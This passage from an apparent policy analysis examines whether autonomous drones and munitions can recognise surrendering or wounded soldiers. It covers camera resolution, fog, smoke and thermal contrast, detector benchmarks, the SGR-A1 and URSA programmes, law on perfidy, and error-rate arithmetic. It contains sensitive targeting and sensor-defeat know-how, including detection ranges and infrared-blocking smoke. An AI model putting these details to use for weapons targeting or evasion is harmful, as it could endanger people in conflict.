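The laboratory scored each condition by the detail observers needed for a roughly even chance of success. Its scale differs from Johnson's, so the scores are not line pairs. For long-wave thermal images, the scores were 16 for video and 63 for stills by day, and 24 and 56 at night. Across all the conditions tested with both video and stills, observers needed two to five times as much detail with stills, which on the laboratory's model shortens the workable distance by the same factor. This is partly because each ten-second clip showed the actor from every side, while each still showed only the front or the left. A drone that flies straight at someone for 4 seconds films them from a single direction, so its operator would probably do worse than the observers who saw the videos. A munition that circles its target gets a view much more like the one in the videos.

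Boettcher and colleagues also assumed that even an expert would get one answer in ten wrong, because observers' performance tends to level off at about 90 per cent however sharp the picture is. Some mistakes in choosing among nine categories, such as taking a US soldier for a US marine, would not affect whether the person was classed as a civilian, so this error rate is not the rate of wrongful strikes. Still, a sharper camera alone may not bring the error rate close to zero.

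*Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects* (Adomeit, 2012) gives figures that can be used directly in the pixel calculation. Adomeit recorded a person holding each of 13 objects in front of the chest and asked 17 observers to identify them, again with no time limit. From the results he derived a standard target 0.24 m in size and 1°C warmer or colder than its background. It takes 2.5 line pairs to see that the person is carrying something, 3.5 to recognise it as a type of weapon or as civilian equipment, and 5 to name the object.

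The table applies these figures and Johnson's to the thermal camera with the 19 mm lens, assuming two pixels per line pair, good contrast and, as in Boettcher and colleagues' work, a person's size of 0.75 m. The last column shows how long a drone flying at 30 m/s would have before reaching its commit point, 30 m from the target.

| Task | Line pairs | Greatest distance for an even chance | Time left |
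|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a person | 1 | 590 m | 19 s |
| Recognise that it is a person | 4 | 150 m | 4 s |
| Identify the type of person | 6.4 | 93 m | 2 s |
| See that the person is carrying something | 2.5 | 76 m | 1.5 s |
| Tell a weapon from civilian equipment | 3.5 | 54 m | 0.8 s |
| Name the object | 5 | 38 m | 0.3 s |

So the 150 m in the earlier example is about right for recognising that a warm shape is a person, but much too far for telling whether they have a weapon. By the time the drone is close enough to tell, it has less than a second left. If the same probability curve applies to hand-held objects, the drone would have to be 27 m away to have a 94 per cent chance of recognising one, and at that distance it can no longer turn aside.

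Adomeit calls his values preliminary because they don't yet cover other viewing angles, ways of carrying the object, or movement. Even if they were off by 30 per cent either way, this drone would still fall short. A longer lens could help, since one of 53 mm would give an even chance at 150 m, but it would narrow the view from 23 degrees to about 8, making the target harder to find and easier to lose. Flying more slowly, or stopping to hover at 50 m, would also work.

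### Fog, smoke, heat and blur

Pixels help only if the target stands out from what surrounds it. Fog scatters some of the light from the target out of the camera's line of sight and adds a grey glow of its own, so contrast falls with every metre. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 2 per cent of the original contrast remains, which gives:

*share of contrast remaining = e^(−3.9 × distance ÷ visibility)*

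| Visibility | At 50 m | At 100 m | At 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 82% | 68% | 46% |
| 500 m | 68% | 46% | 21% |
| 200 m | 38% | 14% | 2% |

Even when visibility is 500 m, a weapon may be unable to check a target at that distance, because low-contrast details, such as a dark rifle against a dark jacket, disappear well before the outline of the person does.

How much smoke blocks a sensor's view depends on the size of the smoke particles compared with the wavelength the sensor detects. Smoke from burning wood or fuel consists largely of particles smaller than a micrometre. They block visible light (wavelength about half a micrometre) far more than the 10-micrometre radiation that most small thermal cameras use. Fog droplets are often 10 micrometres across or larger, so thick fog can hamper a thermal camera nearly as much as a daylight one. Armies also make smoke that blocks infrared,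 for instance by adding metal flakes. The heat of a fire can also mask a nearby person from a thermal camera.

Thermal contrast also changes through the day. Boettcher and colleagues measured a difference of 2.4°C between their actors and the background by day and 3.7°C at night. The difference usually shrinks around sunrise and sunset, as the ground warms and cools, and in hot places the ground can stay close to skin temperature for hours. A detection model from 2005, which Sjaardema and colleagues set out, puts a number on this:

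*line pairs needed for detection = 0.75 × C × [(C ÷ temperature difference)² + 1]*

*C* measures clutter, from 1 in a plain scene to 2.7 in a very busy one. In medium clutter (*C* = 2), the 19 mm camera would have an even chance of detecting a person at about 310 m on the Maryland night and 230 m during the day. If the temperature difference were 1°C, that distance would fall to about 80 m, and at half a degree it would fall to 23 m. The "temperature difference" in this formula includes variation across the target, so a bare face and hands make a person easier to detect even when their clothing is the same temperature as the ground. Once the person stands out clearly, extra contrast does little for finer judgements. When Boettcher's laboratory roughly halved the contrast of its night-time thermal images, preliminary results showed no change in how well observers identified people.

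The makers of a weapon could respond to poor contrast by loosening its target profile so that fainter shapes still match. In a 2019 discussion paper, Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises weapons, explained that very narrow profiles miss real targets whose sensor readings don't quite fit, while cruder ones are more likely to match the wrong thing. A weapon that loosened its profile in fog would therefore be more likely to match the wrong thing just when mistakes are hardest to spot in the sensor image.

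Camera movement also blurs the picture. The detectors in small uncooled thermal cameras take around 10 milliseconds to respond. If the munition from the earlier example circles at 14 degrees per second with a fixed camera, the image shifts by almost four pixels in that time, which is as wide as a standing person appears at 200 m. A stabilised mount removes most of this blur but adds weight and cost.

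No camera can show what is behind a wall or an earth bank. A soldier in a trench may show only a head, and vegetation may hide both hands of someone who has dropped a weapon. Some radars can detect movement through leaves or thin walls, but this shows only that somebody may be there.

### How well software finds people from drones

Recent tests suggest that software for finding people can fail completely in conditions where a human operator would expect it only to get worse. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three common types of detection software on two sets of daylight-camera search-and-rescue images, one showing wilderness from high altitude and the other taken from drone videos of actors playing lost or injured people. They added artificial haze, darkness, blur and other effects at three levels, and kept each detector's settings fixed, as they would be on a real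 mission.

The detectors found between 75 and 89 per cent of people in clear images. They found between 15 and 41 per cent in the heaviest artificial smoke, which let through about a quarter of the light, roughly as much as 180 m of fog would at a visibility of 500 m. In heavy dust they found only 5 to 16 per cent, even though the dust let through almost as much light as the smoke and left almost the same overall contrast. The contrast formula is therefore a guide to when detection will start to get worse, but it cannot predict how well a particular detector will do.

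Darkness had the greatest effect. With one-third of the original light, the best detector found 45 per cent of people in the wilderness images and the worst found none. With 1/22 of the original light, which the researchers compare to dim dusk, none of the three detectors found any of the 1,434 people in the two sets. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also tried one detector on 300 real drone images taken at dusk or at night, and it found 2 of 759 people. Those images showed lit city streets, which the detector had not trained on, so darkness may not explain the whole failure. Training on artificially darkened images raised the score at the darkest level to between 6 and 19 per cent, but the retrained detector found only 4 people in the real images.

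A weapon for use at night would normally have a thermal camera, so these zeros do not apply to it. They are still a warning, because a detector's score in good conditions did not predict where it would stop working. Blurring the wilderness images over 100 pixels, longer than most of the people in them, also removed almost all detections, while a 16-pixel blur on the other set left between 33 and 48 per cent.

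When a detector misses someone, it draws no box on the operator's image, just as if nobody were there. If a weapon fires only at people it has detected, such misses mostly cause it to wrongly hold fire. They become dangerous when the check looks for a reason not to fire, such as a bystander or raised arms, because a poor image will show neither. A self-check that passes whenever the software finds no sign of surrender would therefore pass most easily in fog and darkness.

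The rule should therefore require the weapon to confirm that its image is good enough before it treats the absence of a warning sign as evidence. Part of this is easy. The weapon can use the distance to the target to calculate how many pixels the target covers, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that an aircraft can measure the light around it directly. The rule should also limit false detections. Artificial glare off water raised one detector's false detections from 33 to 655 across 862 images, and each would have been an object that the software mistook for a person.

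Earlier studies reviewed in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that removing haze with software brought only limited gains, and that training the detector on bad-weather images generally worked better. Using several successive video frames can also make detection more robust.

### When combining sensors helps

Combining sensors works best when they fail for different reasons. A thermal camera works in the dark, when a daylight camera fails. On a warm evening, a person's heat may blend into the ground, but a daylight camera may still show them. When smoke hides someone from a camera, radar can supply their distance and movement. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* cites research in which combining different types of sensor improved detection in fog and other bad weather that the software was not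 trained on.

How much combining sensors helps depends on whether their failures are independent. Suppose two sensors each miss one person in ten. If the misses are unrelated, both sensors will miss one person in 100. If half of each sensor's misses have a single shared cause, such as a wall, both will miss about one in 19. Thick fog impairs daylight cameras, thermal cameras and lidar. A dirty window in front of two cameras, or a shaking mount that carries both, can also make them fail together. Deliberate deception may also fool several sensors at once.

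Radar may keep working in that fog, but an 8 m beam cannot show where a person's hands are. The combined system would detect a person and measure their speed, but it would still lack the evidence that the check needs. Better detection can even make matters worse if it lets the weapon find and track people in conditions where its sensors cannot show whether they are surrendering.

A requirement for two sensors should also specify what happens when they disagree. If both must confirm that an object matches the target profile, the weapon will strike the wrong objects less often but will also hold fire on genuine targets more often. If each sensor independently missed one genuine target in ten, the weapon would fail to confirm 19 per cent of them. A sign of protection, such as surrender, should stop the attack even if only one sensor detects it.

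Running two programs on the same image adds much less than a second sensor. The three detectors that Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested work in quite different ways, yet none of them found anyone in the darkest images. A rule that requires a "second source", as the House bill does, should specify a separate sensor or a person observing by other means, and the tests should include conditions likely to defeat both sources.

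## Recognising people who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight

Whether anyone may attack a soldier depends on what the soldier is doing and whether wounds have left them unable to defend themselves. Both are much harder to judge from an image, even a sharp one, than whether a person or a rifle is there.

### The signs and what resembles them

The law doesn't prescribe a single way to surrender. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026), a philosopher's defence of autonomous weapons, lists several internationally recognised signals. Soldiers may lay down their weapons and raise their hands, hoist a white flag or call out that they surrender. Pilots can waggle their aircraft's wings, and ships' crews can lower their flags. A drone needs a microphone to detect a spoken surrender, and even then the noise of its own propellers may drown out most other sound.

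The table gives the main visible signs on land and some things that a sensor could confuse with them.

| Sign | What the sensor must show | What can look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Raised hands | Both arms up, with nothing in the hands | Climbing out of a trench, throwing a grenade, shielding the face |
| Dropped weapon | The weapon leaving the hands and staying on the ground | Lying down to shoot, changing weapons, freeing the hands to carry a casualty |
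| White flag | White cloth that someone is deliberately showing | A bandage, washing, winter camouflage |
| Reversed tank turret | The gun pointing over the rear of the tank | A tank travelling by road, or retreating with its gun towards the enemy |
| Stillness | No movement for a long enough period | Sleeping, hiding, taking aim |
| Movements of a wounded person | Limping, crawling, clutching a limb, collapsing | Crawling under fire, stumbling, reaching for a weapon |

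States disagree about what a white flag means. According to the ICRC, Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic are among those that treat it as surrender, while Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate or communicate. The disagreement makes little difference to the person carrying the flag, because the 1907 Hague Regulations also protect an envoy who comes forward under one to negotiate. But the other soldiers in the unit are still lawful targets if the flag is only a request to negotiate.

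Tank crews have sometimes pointed their guns backwards to show they don't mean to fight. But the Pentagon's 1992 report to Congress on the Gulf War said a reversed turret is not in itself a recognised sign of surrender, and crews often travel that way. A weapon would have to detect something more, such as crew members climbing out with their hands up.

Wounded people behave even less predictably. The ICRC mentions soldiers who lie unconscious, gesture incoherently because of pain, or move towards enemy lines to surrender and get medical care. A weapon that treats any movement towards its own side as a threat would classify the last group as attackers. But a soldier with a shattered leg who keeps firing is still a lawful target.

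### Perception and context

Sparrow argued in 2015 that machines would struggle to recognise surrender, and gave two reasons. The first was perception. He accepted that software might identify enemy troops by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar echo typical of a gun. But a soldier who had just put a rifle down at their feet would still match that description. To recognise the surrender, the software would have to follow the soldier's actions as they dropped the weapon, left cover and put up both hands.

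The second was context, because the actions that signal surrender vary between countries and between types of unit, and the two sides may not share conventions. Sparrow therefore thinks recognising surrender means recognising intentions. Someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control. They also intend the enemy to see this, and to make it so plain that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable. Humans are very good at reading such intentions, but Sparrow thought machines might have difficulty for several decades. The possibility of feigned surrender makes the task harder.

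The ICRC warns that a soldier laying down a weapon and raising both hands could look similar, in sensor readings, to one about to shoulder a weapon and attack. This is convincing for a single frame from a poor camera, which would show little more than a person and a long object. It is less convincing for two seconds of sharp video, because the weapon ends up on the ground in one case and pointing at somebody in the other. The ICRC also says that an autonomous weapon cannot reliably interpret context at all. The public evidence supports the weaker claim that nobody has yet shown that one can.

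### How much an attacker must notice

Wood thinks critics misunderstand the law when they worry that it requires mind-reading. Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so that person must make the intention clear, and the attacker doesn't have to work out hidden wishes. The recognised gestures also involve acts that leave a person less able to fight, such as putting down a weapon. Software can look for those acts without inferring what the soldier is thinking.

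This answers a good part of Sparrow's argument, since he says himself that a genuine surrender is meant to be obvious. But software can miss a signal that is obvious to a human. If a soldier knelt in front of a drone, pressed his palms together and shook his head, most people would understand that he was surrendering, even though he had used none of the standard gestures. Article 41 also covers anyone whom the attacker *should* recognise as surrendering, so a weapon that recognises only the standard gestures could miss people whom the law protects.

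Wood also says that machines can reliably recognise people laying down their arms and raising their hands, and that some weapons already do. In his footnote, he writes more cautiously that certain South Korean guns "are claimed" to have this ability, and he cites two articles from 2015.

Wood applies the Rendulic Rule to wounded soldiers. The rule comes from a trial after the Second World War and judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look at people before firing, so they must spare some soldiers whom a pilot attacking the same trench could not have recognised as wounded. Wood would judge each autonomous weapon in the same way, according to its sensors and its distance from the fighting.

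The danger is that a manufacturer could reduce what the user has to notice by fitting a worse camera. Wood replies that a weapon's limits determine where and when its user may deploy it, rather than excusing the user. He accepts that all autonomous weapons arguably need some minimal ability to recognise people who are hors de combat, unless commanders use them in a way that avoids the problem, such as for single strikes. But he thinks a vital enough mission could justify using a very limited system.

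His comparison with a pilot doesn't fit small drones well. A drone 50 m from a soldier, with a working camera, is in a position more like the infantry's in the trench. If it records or transmits its video, investigators can also check later what was visible.

In an earlier paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* (2021), Umbrello and Wood argue for protecting many more people. They start from the part of Article 41 that covers anyone in the enemy's power. They imagine a tank brigade that meets a platoon of Iraqi soldiers in open desert. The soldiers have rifles that cannot harm a tank and no visible means of calling for help. Umbrello and Wood argue that these soldiers are hors de combat, even though they are healthy and armed and have not surrendered. If the tanks were escorting foot soldiers, whom the rifles could kill, the same platoon would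 be a lawful target.

They apply this reasoning to an autonomous Reaper drone on its way to attack an insurgent leader. The drone should spare an armed company that cannot harm it, but could attack that company if the drone were protecting commandos on the ground. They conclude that no single programmed standard could work, even for one type of weapon, and that commanders must be able to change how a weapon classifies people as the situation changes.

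The advice about commanders is sensible even if one rejects the examples, which are harder to accept. Air forces routinely bomb troops who cannot hit back, and soldiers who cannot harm a drone may still kill someone later. Umbrello and Wood admit that they have no direct answer to a similar objection about a military train far from the front. Wood now seems to take a narrower view. In his 2026 article he calls it "arguably incorrect" to treat every defenceless enemy as in the attacker's power, because someone who is neither detained nor incapacitated can still choose to fight. A pause-and-verify requirement could reasonably cover only surrender, incapacity and capture.

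### How well software recognises actions from the air

A self-check for surrender needs software that can tell actions apart in drone video. In *UAV-OVO*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such software works when the camera looks down at an angle not seen in training. They trained it on 13,872 videos of 155 kinds of action, all filmed with the camera tilted no more than 30 degrees below the horizontal. They then tested it on 3,100 new videos from the same range of angles and 3,100 filmed at angles steeper than 40 degrees.

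One of the best programs, MViTv2-B, identified the action correctly in 66 per cent of the shallow videos and 34 per cent of the steep ones. The accuracy of another, X3D-M, fell from 68 per cent to 25 per cent. A correction that Xia and colleagues designed for this problem raised the best score on steep videos to only 36 per cent.

Choosing among 155 actions is harder than deciding whether someone is surrendering, so these figures don't predict how often a weapon would miss a surrender. The viewing angle may not explain the whole drop, because nearly a third of the steep-angle videos were additional recordings, almost all from a different model of drone. But the drop is large enough that relying on a test from one angle would be a serious risk.

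A drone flying 20 m above the ground films a person 150 m away at a shallow angle of about 8 degrees. The view is much steeper from a munition in a 45-degree dive or a drone hovering overhead to drop a grenade. From directly above, arms raised straight up almost disappear into the outline of the head and shoulders. A weapon that can recognise surrender on its approach could therefore fail to recognise it in its final dive.

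A weapon watching from above may also lose track of who has surrendered. Soldiers who have surrendered remain protected even if they lower their tired arms or sit down to wait. If a circling munition loses sight of a group for several seconds, it must then identify which of them had surrendered.

*Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026) tested software that matches people filmed by a drone with people filmed from the ground. The software's top match was correct 36 per cent of the time when the drone was 10 m up, and 16 per cent at 15 m. A munition might do better, because matching two views from the same drone should be easier, but most munitions fly much higher than 15 m.

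Xia and colleagues designed their test around viewing angle, so it does not isolate the effect of darkness. But software usually has to find a person before it can classify what they are doing, so the failures that Vinaykumar and Kamasani found in dim images would prevent many surrender checks from starting.

No public collection of surrender gestures filmed from drones seems to exist, nor does any published software trained to recognise them. Researchers use more general collections. *Beyond the Horizon* (2025), another study of action recognition from drones, used three, ranging from 240 clips of 13 outdoor actions to 67,428 videos of 155 actions.

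Film shot from the ground is a poor substitute for aerial film. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, reports that the performance of two standard person detectors fell by 30 and 50 per cent when researchers moved them from ground-level to aerial images. An army could film from the air while its own troops act out surrenders, but they would probably make tidier gestures than people who are frightened, exhausted or hurt.

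*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) is more optimistic. It describes recognising protected symbols, basic signs of surrender and potentially people who are hors de combat as problems that range "from easy to difficult, but not impossible". Its example is software that finds the protective markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. This is at the easy end because the markings have a standard design and are meant to be seen.

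Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, might reduce the need for special training data. A weapon's maker could ask such a model whether anyone in the picture appears to be surrendering. The model could also read a handwritten sign or take account of the rest of the scene, which would partly address Sparrow's worry about context.

*UAVBench and UAVIT-1M* (2026) provides a benchmark for these models on images from low-flying drones. But a good general score would not show how often a model misses a surrender. A model also cannot recover detail that the camera did not record.

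These models may also be too slow for the last seconds of an attack. They seem better suited to a circling munition or to alerting an operator.

### Recognising the wounded

Most research on finding casualties aims to rescue them. In *ATRACT*, Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026) built a system to help medics decide which soldiers need help first. They used a small drone to film healthy cadets acting out an arm injury, a head injury, a limp, and a collapse after walking. The cadets also crawled and ran as uninjured soldiers would. Each wore a chest sensor that recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and movement. Using both the video and the sensor data, the system identified the action correctly 85.7 per cent of the time.

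A weapon could not be expected to get the same result, because enemy soldiers will not be wearing sensors that send it their pulse. The data were also partly artificial. The participants were only pretending to be hurt and had healthy vital signs, so for three of the injuries the team altered the readings with software trained on intensive-care records. This could have made those injuries easier to tell apart than real ones.

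The categories do not match the law either. A limping soldier may still be able to fight, while the system counts crawling soldiers as uninjured, even though one with two broken legs may only be able to crawl. These simplifications are reasonable for a tool that advises medics, who can look again before acting, but they would be dangerous in a weapon.

*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes that autonomous weapons should themselves assess from daylight or infrared images whether a person is surrendering, wounded or unarmed, and alert the operator if possible. The paper illustrates the need for this with pictures from recent conflicts that show drones about to drop explosives on soldiers, some of them wounded.

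A weapon that can wait has a much better chance of recognising an unconscious person. Four seconds without movement is very weak evidence, since a sniper may keep still for longer. A hovering drone could watch for several minutes, and Ahmad and colleagues cite work on measuring breathing rate without touching the casualty. But an unconscious soldier and a hiding one may both lie still and breathe normally.

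Because the signs of incapacity vary so much, it may be better to require evidence that the person can still fight. Wood suggests a similar rule for civil wars in which fighters look like civilians. The weapon would hold fire until it detected a violent act, such as someone aiming a gun at friendly troops. This rule would also protect most wounded or surrendering soldiers, including those who use gestures new to the software. But it would spare many soldiers whom an army may lawfully attack, such as those sleeping or carrying ammunition. Sparrow considered allowing autonomous weapons to target only people who are actively firing, and thought this would sacrifice a good part of the weapons' military value.

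### Machines that challenge people

A weapon can also give people instructions and monitor how they respond. This reduces the problem of context, because the software only has to determine whether a person has obeyed a particular instruction, rather than interpret every possible gesture.

The best-known example is the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that the South Korean company Samsung Techwin built for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), an essay in favour of such guns, says the gun can detect people up to two miles away by day and one mile by night, then issue a spoken warning and recognise "surrender motions", such as dropping a weapon and raising the hands. If the intruder doesn't surrender, the SGR-A1's machine gun can hit them from up to 800 m away. The essay, one of the two articles on which Wood bases the claim that machines already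 recognise surrender, gives no test results.

Other accounts add little evidence. Kumagai (2007), in *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone*, describes pattern-recognition software that distinguishes humans from animals and objects. Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot* says that the gun treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy and tries to identify them by voice recognition and an access code. A 2007 photograph published by Human Rights Watch (2012) shows the gun in a test with a "surrendering enemy soldier", but not whether the software recognised the surrender. None of these accounts reports how many surrenders the gun missed in testing.

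It is also unclear whether the SGR-A1 can fire by itself. Velez-Green cites several reports that it can, but Samsung has repeatedly denied this. In 2007 the company said that a person had to turn a key before pressing the fire button. If that is right, the software only had to advise an operator.

These are close to the easiest conditions for recognising surrender, because the gun is fixed in place, civilians do not enter the zone, and there may be minutes to decide whether to fire on an intruder who is on foot. An attack drone has none of these advantages.

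DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a more ambitious programme, URSA, which tried to detect hostile intent rather than surrender. DARPA's *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy* describes the aim as telling hostile people from innocent ones in cities before US troops meet them, with humans making the final decision about how to respond.

Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018) gives an example from DARPA. A sensor detects someone walking towards a military base, and a drone warns them through a loudspeaker to stay away. The person runs into a building and comes out by another door. A second drone sets off a flash-bang device at a safe distance and gives a sterner warning. A third shines a harmless laser dot on the person, who keeps walking in the same direction. The system alerts its human supervisor only at this point, with a summary of the warnings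 and the person's reactions.

Someone who is frightened, deaf or unable to understand the language might not obey a warning, and someone with a serious wound may be unable to. Obeying a warning is good evidence of surrender, but failing to obey is much weaker evidence of hostility. Repeated warnings also take time and give away the weapon's position.

URSA reached field trials. Kitware, a software contractor, says three teams took part in the first phase and only its own went on to the second, with testing planned until spring 2022. Ravenswood Solutions, which helped to run trials, says it recruited 150 people to play hostile and non-hostile roles and react to the system's challenges. This is a sensible design because the organisers know each person's role and can count the system's mistakes. After a demonstration in April 2023, Colonel Jonathan Bennett of the US military police wrote that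 the visiting officers were "highly impressed". Neither Bennett nor Kitware says how often the system mistook an innocent person for a threat.

### Surrenders to drones and ground robots

Soldiers have surrendered to unmanned machines since at least 1991. During the Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, waved white cloths at a Pioneer drone launched from the battleship USS Wisconsin. The drone was finding targets for the ship's guns, and the soldiers had apparently learned that shells followed it. Sailors watching the drone's video recognised the surrender.

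In May 2023 Ruslan Anitin, a Russian soldier alone in a trench near Bakhmut, used gestures to plead with the pilots of the Ukrainian drones attacking him. The pilots understood and dropped him a note telling him to follow a drone, which led him to Ukrainian lines. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and explosive-carrying ground robots in the Kharkiv region. According to the brigade, the Russians held up a piece of cardboard saying they wanted to surrender.

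In all three cases, people recognised the surrender through the machine's camera. The surrendering soldiers also improvised their signals, and software trained only to detect raised hands might have missed both Anitin's pleading and the cardboard sign. Armed forces have good reason to publicise successful captures, so these cases don't show how many attempts to surrender drone pilots missed or ignored.

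Sparrow also mentions the view that nobody can surrender unless there is a unit able to accept the surrender and take control of the prisoner. On that view, it would usually be impossible to surrender to an autonomous weapon, and in many roles armies could hardly use one ethically. If people can surrender to a machine, Sparrow thinks that someone who does so could rightfully rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time if no troops are near enough to take them prisoner. The side using the machine might then start to treat every such surrender as a trick.

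The Ukrainian pilots solved this problem by leading Anitin to soldiers who could take him prisoner. A weapon that only held fire and flew away would not solve it. If the weapon stayed to watch, it would have to determine whether a person walking away was trying to escape, because an escape attempt would end that person's protection.

### Ten wrong strikes in 865

Suppose an autonomous weapon encounters 1,000 enemy soldiers, 100 of whom are surrendering. Its check recognises 90 per cent of the surrenders and wrongly holds fire on 5 per cent of the other 900 soldiers. Both rates are invented for illustration.

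The weapon spares 90 of those surrendering and strikes the other 10. It also wrongly holds fire on 45 lawful targets and strikes the remaining 855. Of its 865 strikes, 10 are wrong, or about 1.2 per cent. Its owner could truthfully advertise that nearly 99 per cent of its strikes hit lawful targets, even though a soldier trying to surrender has a one in ten chance of being attacked.

The percentage of wrong strikes also depends on how many people are surrendering, even when the software performs equally well:

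| People surrendering, out of 1,000 | Wrong strikes | All strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong | Wrong holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 933 | 0.2% | 49 |
| 100 | 10 | 865 | 1.2% | 45 |
| 500 | 50 | 525 | 9.5% | 25 |

A weapon could therefore have an excellent record against determined troops and a terrible one against a collapsing army, with no change in its software. Overall accuracy is just as misleading. In the original example, the check gives the right answer for 945 people out of 1,000. A weapon that attacked everyone without checking would be right for 900 of them and would kill all 100 who were surrendering. A requirement should instead limit the share of surrendering people whom the weapon fails to recognise, with a separate limit for the wounded.

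How low that limit should be is partly an ethical question, and Sparrow describes three possible standards. Under the most lenient, the weapon must do as well as human soldiers actually do. Under a stricter one, it must do as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to find out whether the enemy has surrendered. Under the strictest, it must be close to perfect. The weapon in the example passes the first standard if ordinary soldiers in the same position would have attacked 15 of the 100 people surrendering, fails the second if careful soldiers would have attacked only 5, and fails the third in any case.

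A strong practical argument for the lenient standard is that replacing soldiers with a weapon that makes fewer mistakes would save lives. Sparrow objects that we already expect more of soldiers than they deliver, and that we owe surrendering people no less when we send a machine. In favour of near-perfection, he points out that human attention and eyesight have limits, while there is no obvious limit to how well a machine might recognise objects or intentions. He does not choose between the three standards.

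The second standard seems closest to Article 41's test of what an attacker should recognise. To apply it, a weapon's maker would need to know how well careful people recognise someone who is surrendering or too badly hurt to fight, which nobody can work out from battlefield records. The maker could measure this by showing trained observers and the software the same footage and giving both the same time to decide.

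## Feigned surrender, decoys and signals that can be authenticated

Tests with actors who surrender on request would measure how often a weapon misses an honest signal, but not how well the check works once enemy soldiers understand it and try to exploit it.

Soldiers facing an autonomous weapon might pretend to surrender so that it holds fire when it could lawfully shoot, or use a decoy such as a wooden tank to make it fire at the wrong thing. The remedies conflict, because one makes the weapon more likely to fire and the other makes it less likely. Requiring more proof of surrender means that fewer pretenders will fool the weapon, but it will kill more people who are really surrendering. If more proof is required that an object is a target, the weapon will fire at fewer decoys but let more real targets go.

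### Which deceptions are lawful

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I defines perfidy as inviting an enemy's trust in legal protection in order to betray it, and its examples include feigned surrender and feigned wounds. The same article permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false information, which mislead the enemy without inviting that trust. A net over a tank can make the enemy think that nothing is there, but it doesn't lead them to believe that the law forbids an attack, as a soldier's raised hands do.

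| Deception | Intended effect on the weapon | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage, or a pattern that hides a truck from software | Hold fire | Lawful ruse |
| Ceasing fire when a drone appears | Hold fire | Lawful |
| Dummy tank or rocket launcher | Strike the dummy | Lawful ruse |
| Raising hands, then shooting an approaching soldier | Hold fire | Perfidy |
| Red cross on an ammunition truck | Hold fire | Unlawful even if nobody is hurt |
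| Making a civilian bus look like a military vehicle | Strike the bus | Unlawful, because it directs an attack at civilians |

Sparrow calls it unethical and illegal to feign surrender to a weapon and then resume fighting. The law is less clear, because Article 37 prohibits perfidy only when it kills, injures or captures an adversary. A soldier who raises his hands until a drone leaves, or who uses the pause to shoot it down, has harmed no person. Doing the same with a white flag would break Article 38, which bans deliberate misuse of the flag of truce whatever the result. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* suggests new restrictions, related to perfidy, on deliberately tricking a weapon into holding fire. A treaty that required weapons to pause could sensibly include them.

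By contrast, Sparrow considers it entirely ethical for troops to cease fire when a stronger enemy appears, in the hope of escaping notice. If a weapon attacked only people who were firing, enemy troops would quickly learn to stop whenever it came near. The weapon would still be useful, since a drone could stop the fire from a trench just by circling over it.

### What a false surrender gains and costs

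Sparrow argues that a weapon unable to recognise perfidy would be very easy to exploit. Its targets could signal surrender whenever it threatened them and resume fighting once it had moved on. He accepts that the weapon could probably recognise the trick if they opened fire immediately after it broke off its attack. A second surrender by the same unit would be harder to handle, because the weapon would need very high confidence that both surrenders were false before attacking.

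Unless an autonomous weapon records or transmits its sensor data, no one can identify and prosecute perfidy committed against it. If it only records the data, destroying the weapon also destroys the evidence.

The tactic can work even without deception, if Sparrow is right that people who surrender may rejoin the fighting when no troops come to take them prisoner. They are protected during the attack and lose little of their long-term ability to fight.

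But a soldier who feigns surrender has to put down the rifle, leave cover and stay in view with empty hands to pass a demanding check. Meanwhile the soldier is out of the fight and could be captured if enemy troops are near. Soldiers who do this together also give up their position for a while, which may be all the attacker wanted.

When a soldier fakes or breaks a surrender, the worst harm may fall on others who have given up. Videos from Makiivka, in eastern Ukraine, in November 2022 show Russian soldiers lying on the ground after apparently surrendering to Ukrainian troops. Another Russian then comes out shooting, and later footage shows at least eleven of the Russians dead. Ukraine described the episode as a feigned surrender, though the gunman may have acted alone.

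How a weapon should respond depends partly on how common feigned surrender is. In the earlier example, a check recognised 90 of 100 people surrendering. Suppose 10 other soldiers feign surrender well enough to pass. If the weapon's owner then switches the check off, the weapon will kill the 90 people the check would have correctly spared as well as the 10 pretenders, a ratio of nine to one. Even if 90 soldiers feign surrender, the ratio will be one to one.

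Sparrow points out that attackers may sometimes fire on people who appear to surrender, if it is reasonable to conclude that they intend perfidy. He infers that a weapon must be able to tell real intentions from false ones. That seems too demanding, because a weapon does not have to fire every time the law allows it to. It could hold fire after every clear signal of surrender and keep monitoring for a hostile act or an escape attempt, either of which ends the protection. It would not need to judge whether the surrender was sincere. It can also accept a greater risk of being deceived, because a drone hovering above a false surrender risks only itself, while an infantry squad that walks up to one may lose lives.

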